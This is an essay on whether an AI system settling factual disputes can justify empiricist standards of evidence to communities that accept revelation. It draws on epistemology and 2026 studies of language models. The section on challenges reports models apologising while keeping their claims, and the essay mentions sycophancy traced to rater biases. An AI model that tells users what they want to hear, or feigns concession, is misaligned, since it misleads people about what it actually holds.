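# Can an AI justify its standards of evidence to people who hold different ones?

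## Disputes in which the parties disagree about what counts as evidence

People who disagree about a fact usually agree about what would settle it. In some disputes, however, one side accepts a revealed text or an inherited tradition as evidence, while the other relies on observation and measurement. Philosophers have studied such disputes since antiquity. The disputes now also concern artificial intelligence, because people ask AI systems to settle questions of fact, and a system must apply some rule about what counts as evidence to do so.

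In a hypothetical case, two communities claim the same hillside shrine. According to the first community's scripture, its founding teacher built the shrine 1,200 years ago. Its scholars can also name each person who passed down the date, going back to people who knew the teacher. The second community arrived in the valley several centuries later and holds that its own ancestors built the shrine. Excavators found charcoal in the mortar of the oldest wall, and a laboratory dated it to about 700 years ago. By law, the site belongs to the community that built it. The heritage board that must apply this law asks an AI system to determine the date, which will decide who holds the site. An AI system whose finding decides or strongly influences a dispute is an AI arbiter.

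The laboratory's method relies on carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that living things take in until they die. After that, half of what remains decays about every 5,730 years. Wood from a tree felled 700 years ago should retain roughly 92 per cent of its carbon-14, and wood from a tree felled 1,200 years ago roughly 86 per cent.

### Norms, sources and fundamental principles

The two communities differ over an epistemic norm, which the philosopher Howard Sankey defines as "a criterion or rule that may be employed to justify a belief" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism*). Many norms concern a source of belief, meaning a way of forming beliefs. The same encyclopedia's *Epistemic Circularity* gives perception, introspection, intuitive reason, memory and reasoning as examples of basic sources. Everyone also uses testimony, the word of other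 people. The first community accepts one more source, revelation, which is what a divine authority has disclosed to human beings.

Most norms rest on more general ones. The rule that carbon-14 is a good guide to the age of charcoal depends on trusting what technicians see on their instruments, expecting a decay rate that physicists have measured many times to hold in the next case, and accepting what follows from both. Paul Boghossian, a philosopher known for his criticism of relativism, calls the norms behind these steps Observation, Induction and Deduction. Observation, for instance, is the principle that if something visually seems to a person to be so, and conditions are suitable, that person is prima facie justified in believing it, meaning justified unless something outweighs that justification.

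Boghossian treats these principles as fundamental, meaning that their holder cannot derive them from any other epistemic norm he or she accepts. Kusch, in *Boghossian on Epistemological and Moral Relativism*, illustrates this with Boghossian's own examples. Observation is fundamental. The norm that a person who sees what looks like a dog may believe that there is a dog is derived, since it is only Observation applied to dogs.

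A norm of trusting revelation might be derived from other norms, or it might need no support from them. In *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, the philosopher John MacFarlane examines Boghossian's version of the norm, which is that certain propositions are prima facie justified if they are the revealed word of God as claimed by the Bible. Suppose that the first community trusts its scripture because of ordinary historical evidence that the founding teacher was a prophet. Its norm is then derived, and both communities can examine the evidence with methods they share. If the community's trust has no such support and, by its own standards, needs none, the shared methods give the two sides much less to work with. Boghossian thinks that real believers hold the norm as a derived one, but MacFarlane finds his argument for this unconvincing.

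The AI in the shrine case follows the empiricist standard, the practice of settling factual questions by observation, measurement and inference from them, giving revelation no weight of its own. Experiments would be needed to find out how closely actual AI systems follow it. An arbiter who follows this standard can still use a scripture as a historical document. If a librarian found a copy of the first community's scripture that described the shrine and was written on parchment 1,000 years old, an empiricist would have to abandon the conclusion that the shrine is 700 years old or explain how a scribe described it three centuries before it was built. The evidence would be the age of the parchment. The standard rules out only believing the scripture's date because the text has a divine origin.

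"Empiricist" and "religious" are still simplifications. Believers also rely on observation, including when they read scripture. Boghossian points out that Cardinal Bellarmine, who warned Galileo against promoting the Copernican theory, read his Bible with his eyes and relied on induction when he assumed that its text would be the same tomorrow. Many traditions also test their own sources. Kusch describes the work of William Alston, a philosopher who defended religious experience as a form of perception but did not think that having such an experience was enough to show it was genuine. For Alston, a Christian who seems to perceive God has grounds to discount the experience if it brings despair instead of trust, or impatience instead of calm. The shrine's scholars would likewise reject a chain of transmitters if two neighbouring names belonged to people who could never have met.

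The AI also relies on testimony, since it has never seen the charcoal and takes the date from a laboratory report. Many devout people would accept the date from the same report without hesitation. The communities share nearly all their norms of evidence. They disagree about one additional norm and about what to do when it conflicts with the rest.

### Disagreeing about a fact, about weight and about evidence

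The parties to a dispute, even a stubborn one, may agree about what counts as evidence. Ranalli (2018), in *What is Deep Disagreement?*, describes two diners, Johnny and Maria. Johnny thinks their restaurant bill comes to $20, and Maria thinks it comes to $22. Because they agree on how to establish the total, Johnny changes his mind when Maria shows him the bill or he finds the mistake in his addition.

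In Ranalli's contrasting case, two neighbours disagree about the age of the Earth. Henry holds, from a literal reading of the Bible, that it is no more than 6,000 years old. Richard appeals to geology and holds that it is far older. Repeating their reasons seems unlikely to move either of them, since each rejects the other's kind of reason. The dispute also extends to related questions, such as whether the fossil record is evidence of anything. Such disputes tend to persist, but Ranalli leaves open whether the parties could in principle resolve them rationally.

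People can also agree that something is evidence but disagree about how much it is worth, or about how much of it is enough. In *Epistemic Relativism*, Boghossian imagines two people, Marco and Paolo, who have the same evidence. Paolo is more cautious and requires stronger evidence before he believes anything. The evidence meets Marco's threshold but not Paolo's. Boghossian thinks some small variation in caution is reasonable, so Marco may rationally believe while Paolo rationally withholds belief. He also finds this puzzling, because Marco could then give up his belief merely by becoming more cautious, without learning anything new.

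The shrine dispute could take any of these forms. The first community might suspect that the laboratory mixed up two samples. A repeat measurement would settle that, because both sides agree on what 92 per cent and 86 per cent would mean. Or everyone might accept the measurement, but the first community's archaeologist might argue that the charcoal came from a later repair and ask for samples from beneath the foundations. The parties would then be arguing about weight. They would also be arguing about weight if they disagreed over the chain of transmitters, which an empiricist can treat as testimony. Reasonable people could differ on how much weight to give a date after some forty retellings.

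The parties disagree about whether the scripture's revealed status is evidence at all. Giving it no weight can look the same from outside as giving it low weight, since the AI would reach the 700-year date either way. The difference would show in a close case. If half the charcoal samples dated to 700 years ago and half to 1,200, the AI could use the chain of transmitters to decide between the dates, but not the scripture's divine origin, because the empiricist standard gives that origin no weight however evenly the other evidence is split.

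A disagreement about what counts as evidence can also look like one about how much weight to give it. MacFarlane observes that people who accept Revelation may apply the other principles differently because of it. They might require many more instances before accepting a generalisation that appears to contradict the Bible, and might distrust appearances under more conditions. Similarly, a member of the first community could accept radiocarbon dates for every other building in the valley but demand three times as many samples for this one. The archaeologist may take this for ordinary scientific caution, but more samples will help only if they would persuade the person.

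### Justified, justifiable to someone, legitimate

Suppose the AI reports a date of 700 years and the first community loses the shrine. Its members could object that the AI's standard is wrong, that the AI has given them no reason to accept the standard, or that the AI had no right to decide the matter. Answering one of these objections does not answer the others.

Regardless of what the losing party thinks, a standard is justified if there is good reason to rely on it or, on some accounts, simply if it is reliable.

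A standard is justifiable to a person if it is supported by reasons they can recognise as reasons by their own norms. Lynch's more precise condition, in *Truth and Freedom*, is that one person provides a reason to another only if the other would recognise it as a reason, were she aware of her own principles and reasoning consistently with them. This requires a rational connection, which is different from success in persuading. A bribe may change what someone professes without giving her any reason to think it true. She may also have been given a good reason and not notice, because she has overlooked something her own principles commit her to. Lynch stresses that a person can be justified, and can even know something, without being able to provide a reason for it to someone who doubts it.

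That gap matters more in some settings than in others. According to the encyclopedia entry on relativism, Mikkel Gerken holds that in certain conversations the participants presuppose that anyone who makes an unqualified assertion can give reasons for it. Lynch has similar expectations in mind when he mentions the doctor who recommends surgery and the engineer who vouches for a bridge. The same expectation surely applies to a ruling that takes a holy place from one community and gives it to another.

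Legitimacy is the right to make rulings, which is different from being correct. Suppose two farmers dispute where the old boundary between their fields ran, and a surveyor digs up the original boundary stones and fixes the line by satellite. Her method is justified. But one farmer believes that only an oath by the oldest person in the village can establish a boundary, and nothing else he accepts gives him a reason to trust stones or satellites, so her method is not justifiable to him. She would still have the right to draw the line if both farmers had signed an agreement to accept it. If she had turned up uninvited, she would not have that right, even though her measurements would be just as good. The farmers might instead have agreed to toss a coin. Both could have accepted the toss as a fair way to end the quarrel, and the result would have bound them, even though it would not be evidence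 of where the boundary ran.

People who argue about AI arbiters can easily confuse these matters and draw inferences that are unsound without further argument. An engineer may show that the empiricist standard is highly reliable for dating buildings and conclude that the AI is entitled to rule on the shrine. A member of the first community may show that the AI cannot justify its standard to believers and conclude that the standard is arbitrary.

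### The ancient trilemma

An old argument that no standard can be satisfactorily defended comes from *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a Greek sceptical work by Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sextus Empiricus*, 2014). Suppose someone asks why anybody should trust radiocarbon dating. A defender can reply that its results agree with counts of tree rings. The questioner then asks why anybody should trust the counts, hears that careful people made them by eye, and asks why anybody should trust eyesight. The defence may go on like this without end. It may stop at an assumption, in which case, as Sextus points out, an opponent who assumes the opposite deserves no less credence. Or it may become circular, as when the defender supports eyesight by citing what people have seen. *Scepticism, relativism and the argument from the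 criterion* (Sankey, 2012) applies the same three outcomes to epistemic norms: a further norm for every norm, adoption without justification, or a circular appeal to the norm in question.

The trilemma does not help the first community against the second, because a defence of scripture runs into it just as quickly. Philosophers disagree about what follows from the trilemma. Sextus concluded that people should suspend judgement. A relativist, as Sankey reconstructs the reasoning, concludes that one community's norms are as good as another's, because no norm has an acceptable justification and so none is better justified than any other. Sankey rejects that conclusion. Other philosophers question an earlier step. Some deny that people need to defend a source before relying on it, and others deny that circular support is always a fault. The heritage board cannot wait for them to agree, because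 if it suspends judgement about the date, the shrine stays with whichever community now controls it, and the other community will regard that as a ruling.

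## The standards of evidence that AI systems apply

The AI in the shrine case follows the empiricist standard only because the example stipulates that it does. A real system has whatever standards its training produced, and researchers must infer them from its answers. A heritage board that used such a system would need to know those standards before anyone could justify them to the losing community.

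### Where a model's standards come from

Most of the AI systems that people consult are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train these models on a vast number of books, articles and web pages. Nobody gives a model a list of standards of evidence at this stage, but the texts are full of people applying them. Archaeologists cite measurements, historians cite documents and preachers cite scripture, so a model that learns to continue these texts also learns which kind of support usually goes with which kind of claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) suggests one such lesson. Religious writers often treat mystery as fitting, whereas scientific writers treat an unexplained mechanism as a gap to fill, and a model could reproduce both attitudes without reasoning about evidence.

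The developer then has human raters or another AI model compare the model's answers, and adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Raters thereby pass on their own standards, including some they have never put into words. If they prefer answers that cite a laboratory when the question is about an old building, the model will learn to cite laboratories. They can also pass on a preference for agreement. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traces chatbots' habit of telling users what they want to hear partly to biases in people's ratings.

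Developers also write rules for their models. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the character and conduct it wants from them. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document to generate training text and to rank the models' answers. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes, so the rules alone do not establish which standards Claude applies.

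Researchers do not know how much each stage of training contributes. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, found indirect evidence by asking 20 models about a user's wish to change religion. About 36 per cent of the variation in how encouraging the answers were depended on the model, either alone or in combination with the religions involved. The researchers doubt that raw training text alone could produce such differences and suspect the later stages. Their inference is uncertain because companies also train on different collections of text. Guan proposes that a better test would compare the same model before and after the later stages.

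### Written rules on truth, balance and religion

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", meaning that its confidence should match the strength of the evidence, even when this puts it in conflict with an official scientific or government body. Claude should therefore not accept a radiocarbon date merely because a national laboratory issued it. But the rule does not define what counts as evidence, so the first community could endorse all of it and still hold that scripture is evidence of the strongest kind.

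The constitution lists religion among the subjects that need particular delicacy, because people hold their beliefs deeply and reasonable people disagree. On political and social topics, it asks Claude to stay factually accurate and to try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". If Claude treated the shrine this way, the result would depend on whose agreement counted as consensus, since archaeologists may agree about the age of the wall while the people of the valley do not.

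Claude may also answer within a practice without endorsing it. If a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the card without addressing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes the presumption clear and the user can always ask. Claude could also tell a believer what the first community's scripture teaches about the shrine. Doing this well takes knowledge that models often lack. *JaleesBench* (2026), a study of chatbots as spiritual company, describes a test of Islamic law across seven schools in which the best model was only 68 per cent correct. But the heritage board is asking when the wall was built. Askell and Carlsmith regard deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty, so Claude should give the board its actual estimate.

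OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, has a similar document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two rules from the February 2025 version, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". A model could follow both by stating the laboratory's date as a fact and the scripture's date as a view that some people hold. The first community would object that this already decides the dispute.

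Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, found almost no mention of religion in either company's document. They think developers should adopt explicit policies they can defend, rather than leave the matter to whatever emerges from training.

Governments have also begun to write rules. In July 2025 a US executive order made "truth-seeking" a condition of federal purchases of language models, with historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity as priorities. Both of the shrine's communities would say they seek the truth, but only the second would be content with scientific inquiry as the way to find the date. A government can require a method through a purchasing rule without justifying that method to people who reject it.

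### Scientists, spiritual leaders and mysteries

Guan tested whether six models apply the same norms to spiritual and natural claims. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Two of the three studies repeat experiments that psychologists had run on people.

In the earlier of these experiments, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) showed people in 24 countries obscure New Age statements, each attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. One statement was about exploring "the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". People found the statements more credible when they came from the scientist, which the researchers called the Einstein effect. Guan sampled 301 of the 10,195 participants. On a scale from 1 to 7, those 301 gave the scientist an average of 4.34 and the spiritual leader 3.69.

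Guan had each model rate the statements both as itself and in the role of each participant, whose country and religious habits the prompt described. The spiritual leader scored higher than the scientist in ten of the twelve combinations of model and method, and the scores were practically equal in the other two. The largest gap, 4.60 points, came from Qwen answering as itself, when it gave the scientist the lowest possible score every time.

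Guan then rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, replacing the cosmos with the vacuum, and faith and empathy with entropy and symmetry. The new versions were as empty as the old ones, but ten of the twelve combinations now favoured the scientist, mainly because the spiritual leader's scores fell.

The models seem to have rated how well each speaker suited the vocabulary. An empiricist would have given both speakers low scores, since none of the statements reports anything anyone has observed or could check. But Guan used only two statements in each vocabulary, too few to show how general the pattern is. Nobody has collected human ratings of the physics versions, so people might switch too.

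Guan's second study concerns what people will accept as an explanation. Telli Davoodi and Tania Lombrozo (2022) had asked people, largely Christian Americans, about scientific and religious beliefs they held without knowing the mechanism. For example, someone may be sure that the moon causes tides, or that God answers prayer, without knowing how. The participants rated their confidence in such a belief, then imagined asking a trusted expert, who shared the belief, how and why the thing happens. The expert replied either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery", and the participants rated their confidence again.

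"It's a mystery" lowered confidence in scientific beliefs more than in religious ones, by 1.13 points compared with 0.61 on a seven-point scale. "It's unknown" had a similar effect, lowering confidence by 1.00 and 0.61 points respectively.

When Guan had the models answer in the role of the same people, they started from similar levels of confidence. After "It's a mystery", their confidence in religious beliefs changed little (between −0.25 and +0.09), while their confidence in scientific beliefs fell by between 1.01 and 1.58. Ratings stayed almost the same when Guan asked three of the models the question twice without mentioning an expert, so repetition does not explain the fall. The size of the effect depended on question order. Haiku's confidence in science fell by 0.83 points when the scientific belief came first and by 1.95 when it came second.

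In this test the models were predicting what particular people would say, so the results reflect how the models view believers more than the models' own standards. The models predicted that believers would be untroubled by an answer that actually reduced their confidence. An AI arbiter that made the same mistake might assume that the shrine's scholars would not mind an unexplained gap in their chain of transmitters, when they might mind a great deal.

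When the models answered as themselves, their average ratings were between 2.10 and 3.38 for the religious beliefs and between 5.48 and 6.07 for the scientific ones. The religious ratings were so low that the word "mystery" could not reduce them much further. But they are evidence against one explanation of the models' leniency towards religious mystery, that developers have trained them never to express doubt about religion.

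### A reliable forecaster and the limits of a good record

People often trust a source on one subject because it has been right about another. The first community might say that its scripture should be believed about the shrine because it has proved accurate about floods and battles. Guan's third study tests how far models extend this kind of trust.

Guan invented a river village, Harrow, where two men forecast the state of the river each week. The prompt includes a log of 20 weeks, in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10 times, no better than chance. The model then reads an explanation of a local event and estimates, from 0 to 100, how likely that explanation is to be true. Each of eight events has a natural and a spiritual explanation. A summer fever, for instance, is blamed either on the goat pens on the east bank or on the spirits of the burial ground there. The accurate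 forecaster, the inaccurate one, or nobody endorses the explanation. Guan never reveals the true cause.

The main measure is the source contrast,

D = C(strong) − C(weak),

where C(strong) is the model's estimate when the accurate forecaster endorses the explanation and C(weak) is its estimate when the inaccurate one does. If a model gave 60 in the first case and 40 in the second, D would be 20. The table shows Guan's results, first for the ordinary village and then for a version in which the villagers know that spirits exist.

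| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, spirits exist | Spiritual causes, spirits exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

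All six models relied on the log when they estimated what the river would do next. In the ordinary village, five of them also gave the accurate forecaster's word much more weight on natural causes, but hardly any more on spiritual ones. Llama hardly used the log for questions beyond the river.

Some of this difference would arise even under a single standard. When nobody endorsed the spiritual explanations, the models rated them at 7 or lower, and evidence of moderate strength adds few points to such a low estimate. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after new evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. If the accurate forecaster's endorsement multiplied the odds by 2.8, a claim that started at 40 per cent would rise to 65 per cent, but one that started at 5 per cent would rise only to about 13.

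The version with spirits removes most of this difficulty. Guan told the model that it had lived in Harrow all its life and that everyone there knew the river, the orchard and the burial ground had their own spirits. The models now rated unendorsed spiritual explanations between 26 and 63, which left room for the forecaster's word to matter. In Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, the forecaster's word still counted for far less on spiritual causes than on natural ones. The gap was smaller in DeepSeek and disappeared in Qwen, so low starting estimates may fully explain Qwen's earlier gap.

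A defender of the single standard can also reply that skill in reading a river may be better evidence about fevers than about ghosts, and that an empiricist can reasonably apply a good record only to the subjects it bears on. Sonnet's answers fit this account, since it treated the accuracy of the forecasts as evidence about spirits once the story connected them to a spirit. In the version with spirits, Sonnet's contrast for spiritual causes was 3.0 when the accurate forecaster said he read a marked post in the water, and 14.4 when he said a river spirit showed him what to expect.

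In the ordinary village, crediting a spirit only hurt the forecaster. His advantage on natural causes was about 5 to 18 points smaller than when he credited the post, although the log was identical. With GPT-5 the advantage fell to −4.7, so the man with 18 correct forecasts carried less weight than the man with 10. That result is hard to defend on the record alone, though a model might treat belief in river spirits as a sign of poor judgement about fevers. Guan also tested a forecaster who credited his intuition. Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek penalised intuition less than the spirit. Haiku and Qwen penalised it at least as much, so they may be penalising any method that nobody can check.

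Suppose archaeologists had confirmed 18 of 20 flood dates in the first community's scripture. The models' results suggest that most of them might rely on the text more when estimating the age of a wall, and then rely on it less once the scholars explained that a god had revealed it.

The models did not consistently separate natural claims from spiritual ones. Guan also asked about religious claims outside the village, such as the existence of heaven. When nobody endorsed these claims, the models rated them between 27 and 45 on average, far above claims about the spirits of Harrow. DeepSeek gave the forecaster 31.5 points of extra weight on God and the afterlife, but almost none on village spirits.

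Eight pairs of explanations from one invented village are a small sample of the world's spiritual beliefs. In the version with spirits, Guan collected only one answer per prompt from every model except Sonnet, and the models may have been playing a villager instead of reasoning from the premise that spirits exist. Altering the internal activity of two smaller models failed to reveal the cause, because it changed answers indiscriminately. The models were also no longer new, since Guan used GPT-5 and Wingate and colleagues had tested GPT-5.5 by May 2026.

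### Religion in ordinary answers

Guan's prompts mentioned gods or spirits. Many people ask chatbots questions that mention neither, even though a believer might think religion is relevant to the answer. Wingate and colleagues, who work mainly at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities, tested 27 models on 150 such questions about subjects like grief, marriage and honesty. Most of the questions came from real conversations with ChatGPT. An answer earned full credit if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. On average, about 8 per cent of answers did.

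One question was "How old is the universe?" GPT-5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years and cited the cosmic microwave background, the expansion of the universe and the distribution of galaxies. None of the 27 models mentioned religion. The researchers would have liked some acknowledgement of creation narratives, since many of the people they surveyed expected one. GPT-5.4's answer fits the empiricist standard, but so would an answer that described those narratives and gave them no weight as evidence. The study measures whether models mention religion, not whether they accept it as a source of belief. Most of its questions also ask for guidance rather than for facts that evidence could settle.

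The study's design partly explains the size of the gap between models and people. The researchers surveyed 1,125 US adults about 343 candidate questions and kept the 150 on which the models differed most from the survey. They asked what people would expect in a conversation "between two ordinary people", not in an answer from an AI. The typical response was "maybe". The scoring was also stricter than the rule suggests, since GPT-5.4 received no credit for an answer that recommended talking to a "spiritual advisor".

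The researchers' more specific finding, that models bring up religion for abstract questions and neglect it for practical ones, is doubtful. The paper lists grief in one passage among the topics on which models mention religion most, and in another among those on which they mention it least.

Outside critics have questioned the premise more than the method. *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions*, published by the Pagan news outlet The Wild Hunt, raises the question of whether people should consult AI on ethical questions at all. Sinai and Synapses, an organisation concerned with religion and science, reports that the idea for the universities' consortium came from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which runs Brigham Young. A religious sponsor has an interest in the subject, but that does not change the counts. According to Axios' *AI stumbles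 on questions of faith* (2026), the researchers believe models should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them.

Israelsen and colleagues' study of conversion comes closer to showing models applying a norm of evidence. They told each model that the user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another, covering all 182 ordered pairs of 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism. On average the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism, a ranking that a simple secular prejudice would not produce.

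When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of the group's "well-documented history of failed prophecies". An empiricist would recognise a source of revelation's poor track record as a good kind of argument against it. But Wingate told Deseret News that models list grievances against the Jehovah's Witnesses but not against other religions. If that is right, the models apply an empirical test only to the Jehovah's Witnesses. Israelsen and colleagues do not describe the unequal treatment as bias, because religions differ in ways that might justify it, such as how much commitment they demand.

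### How models respond to a challenge

If the first community called the AI's date baseless, it would want the AI to give a reason for the date, not just repeat it. Alnasser and colleagues studied how 14 models respond to such challenges. They asked each model 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, then challenged the answers with prepared replies such as "Your reasoning is flawed". An AI judge classified the 32,340 responses.

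The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of responses, softened it in 18 per cent and abandoned it in 15 per cent. They rarely replaced it with another. In 55.9 per cent of responses they gave reasoning, such as a logical or causal account, and in 12.0 per cent they named a source of evidence. In the remaining third or so, they either repeated the claim without support or appealed to authority in general terms. The models differed greatly. Grok 4.1 named evidence 50 percentage points more often than average, while Mistral 7B repeated its claim without support 47 points more often than average.

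Models often appeared to concede when they had not. A third of the responses contained an apology, and 59 per cent of those kept the original claim. A community receiving such a reply might reasonably think the AI had reconsidered its evidence.

On factual questions, the models were usually right to keep their claims, because about 96 per cent of their initial answers were correct and the challenges contained no counter-evidence. The models also had no search tools to look up sources. A fairer test of reason-giving would supply counter-evidence and search tools.

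None of the prepared challenges came from a user who relied on a different source of belief. If a model correctly explained carbon-14 decay to the first community, the judge would record that it had given reasoning, even if it had not addressed why a measurement should outweigh scripture. It would also be unclear whom else the community should consult. When challenged, models referred users to outside experts or sources in about 30 per cent of responses on health and law but in only 15 per cent on religion, perhaps because religion has no single recognised expert. In the shrine case, referring the parties to either an archaeologist or a scholar of the scripture would favour one side.

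These three teams each used one of the models they were testing as the judge, which introduces some circularity. Alnasser et al. and Israelsen et al. checked their judges against human raters and found reasonable agreement. Wingate et al. leave that check to future work.

### How far "empiricist" describes these systems

The description fits best when a question looks scientific. When asked the age of the universe, the models gave no weight to revelation. They also gave very low estimates for the spirits of an ordinary village. Five of the six models used a forecaster's record to judge natural causes, which is ordinary inductive reasoning.

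A single standard can explain some of Guan's results, through low starting estimates or the limited relevance of a river forecast, but it cannot easily explain how models respond when a question or a speaker sounds religious. Models rated an empty statement as more credible because a spiritual leader had made it, and they appear to have examined the prophecies of one religion and not those of others. The present evidence is thin and comes from models that developers have since replaced, but it fits better with models applying separate rules to separate domains. It is uncertain whether they apply even those rules consistently, given how much the order of two questions affected Haiku's answers.

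Someone who defends a single empiricist standard has to show that observation and inference deserve trust and that revelation deserves no weight of its own. If they instead defend separate rules for different kinds of questions, they also have to justify the boundary between them and explain why a given question falls on one side of it.

A model could treat the shrine's date as a scientific question or a religious one, because it is both the age of some mortar and part of a holy teacher's life. If the model treated it as a scientific question, it would exclude the scripture's authority without weighing it, and the first community would want to know why. If it treated it as a religious question, it might defer to the scholars, and the second community would have the same complaint. The wording alone might determine how the model treats the question, as it did when Guan replaced New Age terms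 with physics. Before relying on such a system, the heritage board could ask it both "When was this wall built?" and "When did the teacher found this shrine?" and check whether the dates agree.

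## When circular support for a method is a fault

Anyone who defends trusting eyesight by citing what people have seen is arguing in a circle, and Sextus counted circular defences as failures. Many philosophers now think some circular support is legitimate, though they disagree about which. The question also arises for AI, because the evidence that a model's standards are good may come from those same standards.

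### The track-record argument

The current debate goes back to William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), a paper about whether people can be justified in believing that their sources of belief are reliable. A source is reliable, in Alston's sense, if it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it. It would not have to do so in a world run by a deceiving demon. His main example is sense perception, and the simplest argument for its reliability is a list of its successes:

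1. At time t₁, someone formed the perceptual belief that p₁, and p₁ was true.
2. At time t₂, someone formed the perceptual belief that p₂, and p₂ was true.
3. The list goes on in this way through a large and varied sample, in which, for example, 97 per cent of the beliefs were true.
4. Therefore, sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

This is a track-record argument, which infers that a source is reliable from the truth of most of its past outputs. Suppose p₁ is the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Before adding p₁ to the list, somebody has to check whether there was a goldfinch, and the obvious way is to look. The second half of each premise, that the belief was true, therefore comes from perception, the same source the conclusion is about.

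Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It differs from logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises, as in "perception is reliable, therefore perception is reliable". That inference is valid, but nobody could use it to establish anything. The premises of the track-record argument are about goldfinches and trees, not reliability. The person who uses the argument takes the reliability of perception for granted only in practice, by believing what she sees.

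*Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) gives a more exact definition. An argument for a source's reliability is epistemically circular for a person if she believes at least one of its premises because she used that source, and would not otherwise be justified in believing that premise. The definition refers to a person because the same argument could be circular for one being and not for another. For example, a creature that detected goldfinches without any senses could check human eyesight against its own findings.

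### Cameras, predictions and other observers

Human beings cannot do that, and Alston examines the most promising substitutes. A camera could film the window all day, but someone would have to look at the pictures. Other machines could read the pictures and record what they found, but eventually a person would have to read a display. Theory does not avoid the problem either. Astronomers used Newton's mechanics to work out that Neptune existed, and where it was, before anyone had seen it. An equally powerful science of ecology might reveal that a goldfinch must have been at the window, but ecologists would have built that science on observations and would need more observations of this garden to apply it.

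A less direct defence is that perception works. It lets people predict and control events, and independent observers usually agree about what is in front of them, which would be hard to explain if perception were unreliable. But people rely on perception to learn that a prediction came true or that other observers agree. Alston also considers an argument inspired by Wittgenstein, that without reliable perception people would have no common language and so could not even ask whether perception is reliable. He replies that only observation of human beings gives anyone reason to think that people have to learn their language rather than being born with it.

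Alston calls a source basic if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability must use premises drawn from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are basic, but does not claim to have proved it. An argument from pure reason, like the one Descartes attempted, might establish the reliability of perception without premises drawn from the senses.

Archaeologists can test radiocarbon dating on a building whose construction somebody recorded at the time, so it is not a basic source. Support for it becomes circular only when a questioner goes on to ask about eyesight, memory and induction, which the first community also needs to read its scripture.

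### How a circular argument might still justify

Alston concludes that this circularity does not stop the track-record argument from justifying the belief that perception is reliable. An argument can justify a conclusion for someone only if she is justified in believing the premises, the premises support the conclusion, and she did not already need to be justified in believing the conclusion. Circularity seems to violate the last condition. If she may believe that she sees the goldfinch only once she has good reason to think perception is reliable, the argument can't supply that reason, because she needs it before she can accept the premises.

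Alston argues that a person who relies on perception to form a belief does not have to be justified in thinking that perception is reliable. On the principle he proposes, her perceptual belief is justified if she bases it on how things appear to her senses and has no overriding reason against it. She can therefore start with justified beliefs about goldfinches, for example, and end with a justified belief that perception is reliable, which she did not have before.

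Alston defends this principle by arguing that the stricter alternative leads to a regress. Suppose that seeing a goldfinch is not enough, and that she also needs a justified belief that seeing is reliable. By the same reasoning, seeing and that belief together are not enough unless she also has a justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on without end. At some point, meeting a condition has to be sufficient whether or not she is justified in believing that it makes her reliable. Alston sees no reason why the first condition, seeing the goldfinch, should not be sufficient in this way.

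This answer suits externalism, the view that a belief can be justified by facts, such as the reliability of its source, that the believer cannot demonstrate. It concerns whether a standard is justified, and Alston admits that it does little to justify the standard to an opponent. Someone who truly distrusted her senses would reject every premise on the list. The argument could help only a person who already relies on her senses but worries that she has no good reason to, which was Descartes's position in the *Meditations*.

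No one can complete what Alston calls full reflective justification, which means showing that a belief is justified, that each premise used to show this is justified, and so on until no question remains. Someone who tries to show in this way that perception is reliable first cites her beliefs about goldfinches. She then defends those beliefs with the principle about sensory appearances, and defends that principle by claiming that perception is reliable. Her conclusion is now one of her premises, so her argument has become logically circular. Alston thinks that trying to justify any belief this fully leads either to such a circle or to an endless series of reasons. An objector who insists that an AI justify its standards without taking anything for granted is therefore asking for something that no human could provide.

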